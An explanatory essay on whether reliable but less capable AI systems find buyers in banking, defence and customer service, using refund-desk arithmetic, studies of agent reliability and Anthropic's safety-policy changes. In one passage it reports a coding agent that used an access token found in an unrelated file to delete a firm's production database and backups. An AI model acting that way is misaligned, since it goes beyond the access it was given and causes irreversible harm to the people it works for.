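# Can a safer but less capable AI system find buyers? Reliability as a selling point in defence, banking and other high-stakes work

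## What is being sold, and when a less capable system is worth more

Companies, banks, hospitals and armed forces now buy artificial intelligence for work in which a mistake can lead to a death, the loss of a licence or a large financial loss. Many of these products are built on large language models, programs that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on large amounts of text and rent to customers. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look up records, send payments or run code as well as write answers.

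Developers usually advertise capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete at its best. A buyer with a lot to lose from mistakes may prefer a system that does less but makes fewer of them. If enough buyers have this preference, developers can make money by building safer systems. Otherwise, the pressure for safety has to come from regulators, courts or the developers' own scruples, and it has to overcome commercial incentives.

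### Capability, reliability and safety at a refund desk

An airline might use an AI assistant to handle refunds. The assistant's capability shows in the hardest claim it can settle, such as one involving a partly used ticket, a voucher and two currencies. Its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what the airline wants across repeated runs and changed conditions. The same claim should get the same answer on different days, however the passenger words it. Its safety is how well it avoids serious harm to the airline or its passengers, such as paying an impostor or exposing someone's travel records.

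In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and scored an agent's consistency on it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, while four out of five score 0.36. Zero out of five also scores 1, because an agent that always fails a given task is at least predictable, and its owner can send such tasks elsewhere. A less capable system can therefore be, in their phrase, "highly reliable within its envelope". They score safety separately, using the probability of a violation multiplied by its severity, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. One of their two tests simulates a customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common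 violation in that test across the models studied.

A guardrail limits what a system may say or do. It can be built into the model's training or imposed through a filter, a permission, a contract or a requirement that a person approve the action. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends combining several kinds, including senior review of changes that affect revenue or compliance, validation of outputs, and ways to escalate to a person and roll back an action. Guardrails can also cause over-refusal, where the assistant declines a legitimate claim. Refusal risk is the wider chance that a system or its vendor declines a task the buyer considers authorised.

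Abstention is a form of restraint in which the system declines to answer or act because it is unsure, and passes the case to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers with a "reject option", which balance the harm of a mistake against the drawbacks of declining.

Abstention mainly prevents silent errors, wrong results that nobody notices before they take effect. Air Canada's website produced one in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares and read in its reply that a passenger could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and the airline then refused the refund. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British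 Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of the website against another.

An error is "silent" if nobody notices it before the result takes effect, though it may be obvious afterwards. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an article on IBM's site, recounts how a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a car-rental platform. The agent had run into a mismatched credential during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The founder was still restoring service thirty hours later. The damage an error can do depends partly on authority exposure, meaning the data access, system connections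 and power to act that a firm gives the system. Other failures go unnoticed for much longer. In Digital Today's account of a CNBC report, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft described autonomous systems failing quietly and at scale, with small errors accumulating over time.

### How errors compound

To issue a refund, a system must find the booking, confirm the passenger's identity, read the fare rules, compute the amount and send the payment. Suppose that every step must go right, and that each does so with probability p regardless of what happened before it. Then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time at 95% a step, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%. By the same formula, a system has an even chance of finishing a task of 13 or 14 steps at 95%, about 69 at 99%, and nearly 700 at 99.9%. Small gains in reliability per step therefore let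 a system finish much longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses this by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as it goes.

This calculation has become a sales argument. In *Enterprise AI should be judged on finished work*, Dua uses the example of twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, to argue that intelligence is becoming plentiful and "dependable work" scarce. He runs E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company that sells the infrastructure he recommends.

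The formula's weak point is its assumption that the steps are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats this assumption as "a useful null model", not a confirmed law. According to the survey, real runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. One reason is that an agent's earlier errors, which remain in the text it works from, can make later errors more likely, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) documents. If errors cluster in this way, more runs will be free of errors than the formula predicts for the same average error rate, but the bad runs will be worse. The formula also ignores recovery from errors, which works in the buyer's favour. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints from which an agent could restart after a wrong turn, and achieved higher success rates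 than the methods they used for comparison. Reliability also depends on the kind of work. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents that act through a body may fail after a few actions, while web agents can remain reliable over a similar number.

*Less Is More* (2026) compared several designs for a chatbot that answers questions about program code. With one model, the agent that chose its own tools got 25.0% of results right, against 58.3% for a design with less autonomy. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and the paper calculates that 90% accuracy per step would by itself reduce success to roughly 59%. It also notes that the experiment did not isolate compounding errors as the cause. A buyer can use pⁿ as a first estimate but has to measure success on whole tasks before relying on it.

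### When the less capable system is worth more

The figures in this comparison are illustrative. System A attempts every task. It is right on 95% and silently wrong on 5%, which is what a five-step refund at 99% a step would give. System B hands 30% of tasks back to a person, is right on 69.5% and silently wrong on 0.5%. A right answer is worth 10, a silent error costs *L*, and a hand-back is worth nothing. The average value per task is then:

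- System A: 9.5 − 0.05*L*
- System B: 6.95 − 0.005*L*

B is worth more once *L* exceeds about 57. Over a hundred tasks, B produces 25.5 fewer right answers, worth 255, and 4.5 fewer silent errors; 255 divided by 4.5 is just under 57. A silent error therefore has to cost nearly six times what a right answer earns before B is worth more. The 2.55 per task lost by using B is a safety tax (also "alignment tax"), the performance, money or time lost in making a system safer.

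*L* is an average over all silent errors, and most buyers will find it hard to estimate. If a correctly handled enquiry saves an airline ten dollars, again an assumed figure, the $812 in the Moffatt case is far above the break-even of $57. But most wrong answers never reach a tribunal. Leaving aside staff time and bad publicity, the average exceeds $57 only if about one wrong answer in fourteen costs the airline as much as Moffatt's did. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so the estimate depends on events that a firm may not yet have seen. The airline's *L* also excludes the losses of passengers who never complain. These losses are an externality, a harm to someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller of the AI system.

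B's advantage depends entirely on handing back the right tasks. If it handed back 30% at random, its errors would fall only from 5% to 3.5%, its value would be exactly 70% of A's, and it would beat A only where A already loses money. A useful hand-back requires calibration, which is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. It also requires the ability to distinguish tasks the system will probably get right from those it will probably get wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues measure separately and call discrimination. System A could report 95% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated, yet give no hint of which tasks to hand back. A vendor's claim to have trained a model to abstain needs the same scrutiny. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent benefit of such training comes largely from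 better answering, and little of it from better decisions about when to decline.

A usable confidence figure allows a simple rule for deciding whether the system should answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a right answer at 1, a wrong one at −*L* and a needless refusal at −*C*, and shows that it is best to answer only when the probability of being right is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). On the scale used here, with *L* at 57 and free hand-backs, the threshold is 85%. The paper's test of 20 models includes a contrast similar to that between A and B. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, yet Gemini scored higher on the paper's measure of utility because it declined far more of the questions that had no good answer. Such questions make up half the test, and language models supplied most of the cost estimates, so the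 ranking may not hold for a bank's or an airline's workload.

The break-even penalty for a wrong answer can be far lower than 57. On a test of short factual questions in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. If a right answer is again worth 10, the cautious model is worth more once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.4, because per 100 questions it gives up two right answers and avoids 49 wrong ones. Abstaining gives up few right answers when a model is mostly guessing, but many when it is nearly always right, as System A is. OpenAI also observes that most public scoreboards count only right answers, a measure on which o4-mini comes out ahead.

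The most debatable assumption is that a hand-back has zero value. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that once a declined case passes to another decision maker, the output of the whole system matters. If a clerk settles the returned claims at a net value of 5 each, B gains 1.5 per task and the break-even falls from 57 to about 23. The payments company Klarna now values its human staff more than it once did. Its chief executive said that too much weight on cost had lowered the quality of its customer service, and promised to invest in human support, Fortune (2025) reported. The next handler could also be a larger model, as in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025). Hand-backs can also do harm if passengers wait for days or no clerk is free. Lei and colleagues' default penalty for a hand-back is twice the value of a right answer, which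 raises the break-even to 190, where neither system earns anything.

### Adding a check to the more capable system

A buyer could also keep System A and check its work. Suppose that checking costs *c* per task and catches nine errors in ten, and that a caught error, like a hand-back, is worth nothing. A then yields 9.5 − *c* − 0.005*L*. Its remaining errors are as rare as B's, so A is worth more than B at any *L* if *c* is below 2.55.

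| Cost of a silent error (*L*) | A, unchecked | B | A with a check costing 1 | A with a check costing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 8.45 | 6.45 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 8.25 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6.45 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | 1.95 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | −90.5 | −3.05 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

*Illustrative value per task, with a right answer worth 10.*

High stakes alone therefore don't create a market for the less capable system. Errors must also take a lot of work to catch. If a right answer is worth 10 because it saves a clerk ten minutes, checking keeps the more capable system ahead only if it takes less than about two and a half minutes per task, averaged over all tasks. Some work can be checked that quickly. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews their output before it takes effect.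 They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. In other work the reviewer has to redo the task to find the mistake, so the cost of checking, *c*, approaches the whole value of the answer.

Catching nine errors in ten is also a generous assumption. People tend to stop looking for errors when a system is nearly always right. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. A second model can do the checking instead, but Bengio and colleagues warn that agents that share a base model may fail together. If the check catches only half of A's errors, B is worth more once *L* passes about 128, even when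 the check is free.

So far, the comparison has applied the check only to A. If the 70% of tasks that B completes get the same check, at a cost of 1, B overtakes the checked A once *L* reaches 500. This assumes that the check works equally well on B's errors, which may be harder to spot. Checking both systems raises the break-even point between them roughly tenfold but does not remove it. A buyer with very high stakes may want the cautious system with the check. At the bottom of the table, where all four listed options lose money, checked B still earns 5.25 per task. It loses money only once *L* passes 12,500, and a buyer facing errors that costly should leave the work to people until someone offers a lower error rate.

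### A steadier model, a guarded model or a checking tool

The phrase "reliable AI" can describe different products. One is a less capable but steadier model that does a narrow job and has no abilities beyond it. Dua reports that his customers use compact versions of Qwen, a family of openly available models, to classify text, extract information and sort support requests at a fraction of a large model's cost. Abstaining can be easy for a narrow model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, which a model with no Māori can decline, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. However, small size does not guarantee steadiness. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often more consistent from run to run but generally worse calibrated.

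Unlike a narrow model, a frontier model with guardrails is still one of the most capable models of its day, but there are limits on what it may do. An airline might let such a model draft any refund but pay out only those under $200, sending the rest to a clerk. System B could be System A with a rule like that. The airline can raise the limit as its confidence grows, which the buyer of a narrow model cannot do. But the airline also takes on refusal risk, because the vendor sets some of the guardrails and may design them to protect outsiders from misuse, when the airline wanted protection from mistakes.

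Checking tools sold separately lower *c* for whatever model the customer already uses. Each improvement in checking therefore weakens the case for the steadier model, because it makes an error-prone but capable system a better buy and gives its developer less commercial reason to reduce errors. Demand for safeguards around customer-service agents looks strong in a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders commissioned by the communications company Sinch. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 75% said their firms invest in trust, security and compliance, against 63% for the AI technology itself, and that 74% had shut down or rolled back an agent. Among firms with fully mature guardrails, 81% had done so. Sinch, which argues that communications infrastructure should supply many of these safety systems, attributes the higher figure to better monitoring, which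 lets those firms see their failures sooner. If that is right, firms with weaker monitoring are underestimating their own error rates, and will see less reason than they should to pay for a steadier model, a guardrail or a check.

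## Three answers: reliability sells, capability wins, or customers buy the wrong kind of safety

The refund-desk arithmetic shows when a single buyer should prefer a cautious system. It doesn't show how many such buyers there are, or whether their money changes what AI developers build. Some people think distrust keeps AI out of the most valuable work, so whoever earns trust will win the customers. Others expect the most capable model to win, because safety measures hold a company back and better models make fewer mistakes anyway. Still others agree that buyers pay for safety, but think they pay only for the kind that protects the buyers themselves.

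### Distrust as the brake on adoption

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that safe systems and quick adoption are "actually the same thing", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He called the supposed tension between them an industry talking point. People hold back from AI, he said, because they do not feel they can rely on it and do not understand how it works. He blamed developers for building one system that tries to do everything and replace a whole worker. He thinks tools made and tested for one purpose, such as scientific research, mathematics or keeping a calendar, would do more for the economy.

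*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers evidence that caution slows adoption. The two had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning that inform decisions about people by predicting their future, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most used regression or similar decades-old statistical techniques, with a fairly small set of hand-picked inputs. None used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing every condition it will meet in use.

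Their example is a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model was partly repeating a diagnosis that somebody had already made. A reviewer has a fair chance of spotting such an input in a list of ten, but much less in a list of hundreds.

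The need for safety also slows developers. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and feedback, but they took over two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe enough to attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap", and they consider it a major barrier to useful agents.

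*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, turns this into an argument about lost sales. Carchidi sets two minimum conditions for safety-critical uses, where a failure during operation would harm people or the environment. The system must be accurate, and it must produce the same output each time it receives the same input. He argues that language models fail both conditions, so they have spread mainly through low-stakes work, and firms have had to rearrange their operations around the models' faults. He thinks this helps explain why AI seems to be everywhere while its economic effects remain modest. He relies on Narayanan and Kapoor for the claim that language models are largely absent from safety-critical work, so the two works are less independent than they seem.

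Slow adoption is also weak evidence of a market for reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would adopt AI slowly even where safety is not at stake. Factories took decades to profit from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Where safety does hold adoption back, a regulator often enforces the limit. A hospital that sticks to regression because a regulator would object to anything else has not shown that it would pay extra for reliability. The reply is that who sets the standard matters little to the seller, since a developer whose system meets it can serve customers that its rivals cannot.

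To sell a system on its reliability, a developer has to be able to prove that it is reliable. Suppose a dependable diagnostic tool is worth 100 to a hospital and an undependable one 40, that half the tools on sale are of each kind, and that the hospital cannot tell them apart. It will pay at most 70 for either. If a dependable tool costs 80 to build, nobody will build it, even though the hospital would have paid 90 for one it could trust. Aguirre told the committee that the crucial thing is for an independent body to test systems before they go on sale, which would solve this problem. Carchidi proposes $1.5 billion of federal research money over five years for safety-critical systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. The case that reliability sells is therefore strongest when the reliability is verified, and two of its advocates do not expect buyers to bring that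 about by themselves.

Even if dependable systems sell, one company's care does not by itself make the rest of the industry careful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claims that its success leads rivals to act more responsibly too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as setting an example of responsible conduct and letting "market-like forces" push competitors to follow. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

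Customers play a small part in this account, which is a chief executive's description of his own company. Amodei writes only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" exists for them. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He offers this as support for the strategy, but it is in tension with the idea that safety is profitable, since by his account those choices cost the company money.

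The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition can produce some safety improvements. When users notice that a model has become untrustworthy, they complain, and its developer hurries to fix it. But this pressure doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely, which would require every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. The essay proposes pairing competition with regulation, which it calls "lifting up the floor".

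Anthropic does not claim that the race is enough. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its safety policy, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require something similar. If so, the race worked partly by giving legislators a model to copy. The race may also do harm. Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby pushes others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a standard of safety that he considers "woefully inadequate".

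### Undercut by a less careful rival

The competitive argument against safety spending runs as follows.

1. Two developers start with equally good models and equal budgets. One of them pays for extra testing, monitoring and security, holds models back until they pass, and refuses some requests.
2. Its product therefore costs more, arrives later or does less.
3. Buyers can compare prices and features. They cannot see accidents that did not happen, so some of them choose the rival.
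4. Revenue pays for the computing power and staff behind the next model, so the rival's next model is further ahead.
5. The careful developer either cuts its safety measures or falls behind. In both cases the most advanced systems come from a company with weaker safeguards.

The fourth step makes a small tax matter, because losses compound over generations of models. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer that reinvests everything in capability triples its revenue with each generation, while one that diverts 10% to safety grows 2.7-fold. The careful developer has 90% of its rival's revenue after one generation and 59% after five. With a 1% tax, it would still have 95% after five generations.

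By the same figures, the argument would fail if safety measures raised revenue by about 11% per generation, because that would cancel a 10% tax. Aguirre in effect claims that they raise it by at least that much. Those who expect capability to win think the increase is much smaller, because of the third step.

Anthropic's own account of its business lends the argument some support. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, which describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the American public. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On his reading, Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Lawyers fill such filings with everything that might go wrong, so the warning is not a forecast, but Anthropic would have less reason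 to include it if it thought safety alone would keep its customers.

Those who expect capability to win also argue that buyers face little trade-off between range and reliability. In the earlier comparison, the cautious System B handed back 30% of refunds to cut silent errors from System A's 5% to 0.5%. Suppose a newer model attempts every refund and is wrong on only 0.5%. It is worth 9.95 − 0.005*L* per task against B's 6.95 − 0.005*L*, so it wins by 3 however much a silent error costs. A developer that had spent the intervening year teaching B when to decline would have done better to build the newer model.

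The "bitter lesson" of AI research supports the same conclusion. It holds that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human expertise. Applied to products, it implies that a specialised, carefully tested tool will be obsolete soon after it passes its tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the lesson for research methods but reject it for products. They note that social media recommendation systems use increasingly general models but still need something like a million lines of hand-written code around them. Carchidi objects to the premise about errors. He argues that scores on standard tests have risen without a matching improvement in reliability in the field or in what a developer can guarantee. Both objections could hold even if newer models make fewer mistakes on average. They matter to buyers who need to know beforehand where the remaining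 mistakes will occur.

The competitive argument also assumes that a developer pays the safety tax on everything its system does, but the developer could reserve expensive safeguards for the few actions that might cause a catastrophe. If a safeguard makes an action *k* times as expensive, and the developer applies it to a share *f* of all actions, total cost rises by a fraction *f*(*k* − 1). Making one action in a thousand a hundred times as expensive adds 9.9%. For that money, the developer could have several other models examine each critical action, or give it to a model that engineers have vetted far more heavily. Firms already organise risky work this way, for example by letting a few employees make payments from the company's bank account and having everyone else file a request.

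This reply depends on identifying the dangerous actions accurately. If the screening also flags ten harmless actions for every dangerous one, *f* rises to 1.1% and the cost of the whole system more than doubles. If it misses a fifth of the dangerous actions, and they are all equally dangerous, a fifth of the risk remains however much the developer spends on the rest. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine task when it found the access token. A firm that sorted work by task would have given that one the cheap treatment, so the screening has to check each action as it comes up.

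The developer also cannot always leave the choice to its customers. A bank will pay extra for a heavily checked agent to handle its large transfers, but someone who wants a model's help in attacking a hospital's network will choose an unchecked one. To prevent harms of that kind, the developer has to impose the checks on people who do not want them, and it then also loses some legitimate customers because the model refuses acceptable requests.

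Anthropic has tried a version of this. In May 2025 it switched on its "ASL-3" safeguards for certain models, including classifiers that detect and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it did this alone and at reasonable cost to the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, describes the difficulties in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the changes. Staff in many departments had to build the classifiers into working products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, judge requests for exemptions and get partner companies to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether the result justified the effort. Safeguards aimed at a narrow set of risks can therefore be affordable, at least by the company's own estimate, but computing expenses are only part of the burden.

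Delay is the hardest burden of safety work to limit to particular customers, because a model that comes out six weeks late is late for all of them. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly and presented the six weeks as a precaution to free technical staff for safety and security work. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. The decision shows that a developer under commercial pressure can choose to accept a delay that affects every customer. If the competitive argument is right, the developer will either lose customers as a result or stop accepting such delays, but a few weeks is too short to tell.

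### Paying to avoid only one's own losses

Even if reliability sells and the tax is small, developers may still have little reason to protect anyone who is not a customer. A bank that buys a more accurate fraud detector reduces its own losses, but it gains nothing if the same underlying model also becomes harder for strangers to use in an attack on a water company. Aguirre could call safety and adoption the same thing because he was speaking of safety, reliability and trustworthiness together. These coincide when the harm would fall on the user, but a model can be reliable for its user and still be dangerous to third parties.

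Buyers have reason to oppose some guardrails. A filter against misuse never makes a bank's own work more accurate and sometimes blocks it, so the bank sees the filter only as a risk of refusals. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use is the best-known case of a customer treating a guardrail as a defect. On this view, market pressure strengthens protections against mistakes while weakening protections against misuse, even in the same product.

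In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, ask who decides how safe is safe enough. They take the history of nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but the public, through elected representatives and regulators, had to decide how many deaths were acceptable. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

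Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has held that deliberation for AI, and that developers have filled the gap. They accuse developers of "safety revisionism", keeping the terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. They write that in older fields, safety meant preventing a system from harming the people and things around it, and terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" belonged to established methods of assurance. In AI, they say, safety has become conflated with a model's "alignment" or even its capabilities. They also reject the average human's error rate as a standard, because AI systems fail differently from humans and less predictably.

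Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses, where the gap between buyer and victim is widest. A ministry and a supplier can agree on an error rate that suits them both, but the civilians an error would harm have no say in the contract. Khlaaf and Myers West think the buyer is at risk too, because adversaries could exploit insecure models inside American defence systems. If they are right, some customers are failing to buy even their own safety. A defender of the industry could object that nobody can yet calculate a language model's failure rate as engineers calculate a reactor's, so a numerical limit would keep such models out of weapons systems. Khlaaf and Myers West would accept that consequence, since they say many AI systems would count as unsafe for military use under established engineering principles.

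A more hopeful answer is that products customers buy for their own benefit also protect others. People who work on AI safety have debated whether to found companies on this basis. Those in favour say that a company learns from sales whether its product solves a real problem, while a grant-funded group can spend years on work that nobody uses. They also argue that a product reaches firms whose managers would never read a research paper, and that governments can require a safeguard once firms can buy it. They often cite Volvo, which developed the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use the patent.

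Critics answer that customers pay to have their own problems solved, so a safety company drifts towards working on those problems through steps that each seem reasonable at the time. Some add that AI's mistakes are useful because they slow down mass surveillance and manipulative advertising, so a company that fixes them also helps those projects. Supporters of safety companies doubt that this matters much, since money and national rivalry drive the AI race whether or not anyone sells safety products.

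The seat belt example supports the critics more than its admirers intend, because seat belts protect people inside the car, while protection for pedestrians came later from other measures. Customers' interests do overlap with outsiders' interests, but the extent varies from product to product. A monitor that detects an agent opening files it shouldn't access protects both the firm and the people whose records are in those files. A tool that makes a chatbot less likely to embarrass its owner may protect only the owner.

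Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 tests how well a protection for outsiders holds up when customers are not paying for it. In September 2023 the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. Under the earlier versions, it committed not to train or release models beyond certain capability levels unless matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger that the company had replaced with more flexible responses.

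Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the capability levels had been harder to apply than it expected. For example, its models passed quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the next levels in place. The RAND Corporation judged one of these safeguards, protecting a model against theft by the most capable states, to be "currently not possible".

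Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the underlying argument about competitors as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Futurism reported that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

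An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still in place in the July 2026 version, lists the conditions under which the company would hold back a highly capable model. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic does not promise to delay if rivals are close behind and careless, which is the situation the competitive argument describes.

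None of the stated reasons concerns customers. A law firm that used Claude to check contracts had the same product after the pledge was dropped as before. Supporters of the view that customers buy the wrong kind of safety can fairly cite this, since the pledge protected the public and depended on the company's own resolve. Karnofsky disputes that it protected the public very much. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". On his account, rigid promises make staff work to the letter of a rule and divert them from more useful measures. Meeting the expected standard for theft protection within two years would have meant a pause, perhaps of several years, and he thinks the world would mostly have seen a lone pause as crying wolf. He may be right, but he is judging his own company's rule. The delays that Anthropic chose in November also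 depended on its resolve, and in that case the public benefited.

Investors have a similar blind spot. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The filing's emphasis is reasonable, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the filing also refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* shows how such risks enter an investor's calculation, since Anthropic warns that failing to manage them could damage its brand, business and financial results.

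The best reason to think that private incentives reach beyond the contract is that a company that harms outsiders may face lawsuits, regulators and departing customers, and will then pay for safety to avoid them. A tribunal, for example, made Air Canada compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, for his loss. Liability works when victims know who harmed them, have somewhere to complain, and suffer losses that the company can afford to cover. It weakens as the harm grows, and is weakest for the disasters that people worry about most, because the damage can exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so it has reason to spend at most about $1 billion a year to remove the risk.

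### Where the three views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, including whether reliability is separate from capability. If errors become rarer and easier to predict as fast as models become more capable, a cautious model has no special advantage and buyers should take the newest one. But if errors become rarer on average while the remaining ones stay hard to predict, working directly on reliability can still win developers the customers who have the most to lose from a mistake.

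The size of the safety tax also matters. A developer can survive a 1% handicap per generation for a long time, but can survive a 10% handicap only if safety brings in sales. The form of the tax matters as much as its size, since a developer can limit extra checking to a few dangerous actions, but a delay affects the whole system.

Whatever buyers say in surveys, when they sign contracts they may pay more for a lower error rate or for evidence of one, or they may buy the most capable model and add their own checks.

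The remaining question is whether buyers' demands reduce harm to others. Even if reliability turns out to be distinct from capability, cheap to provide and popular with customers, developers would profit from selling dependable systems to banks and hospitals but have no commercial reason to stop anyone from using the same models against people who never bought them.

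## Does reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the fullest test so far of whether models become more reliable as they become more capable. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks repeatedly, and concluded that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Some of their figures, however, support those who expect more capable systems to outsell safer but less capable ones.

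### How the Princeton study scores an agent

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors do not accept an average success rate as proof that a machine is reliable. America's Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed the standards of several such industries and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

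Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes the same steps and uses the same resources when nothing has changed. An auditor will struggle to follow an agent that handles identical claims in a different order each time, and a finance department can't budget for one that sometimes needs fifty times as much computing for the same request.

Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps after changes that shouldn't matter. The researchers rewrote requests in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. They also renamed database fields, reformatted dates and made tools fail. They divided the accuracy under each change by the normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent that is usually wrong can therefore get a perfect score if the changes don't make it wrong more often.

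To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the stated confidence is 90%, the squared gap is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety, which has its own score.

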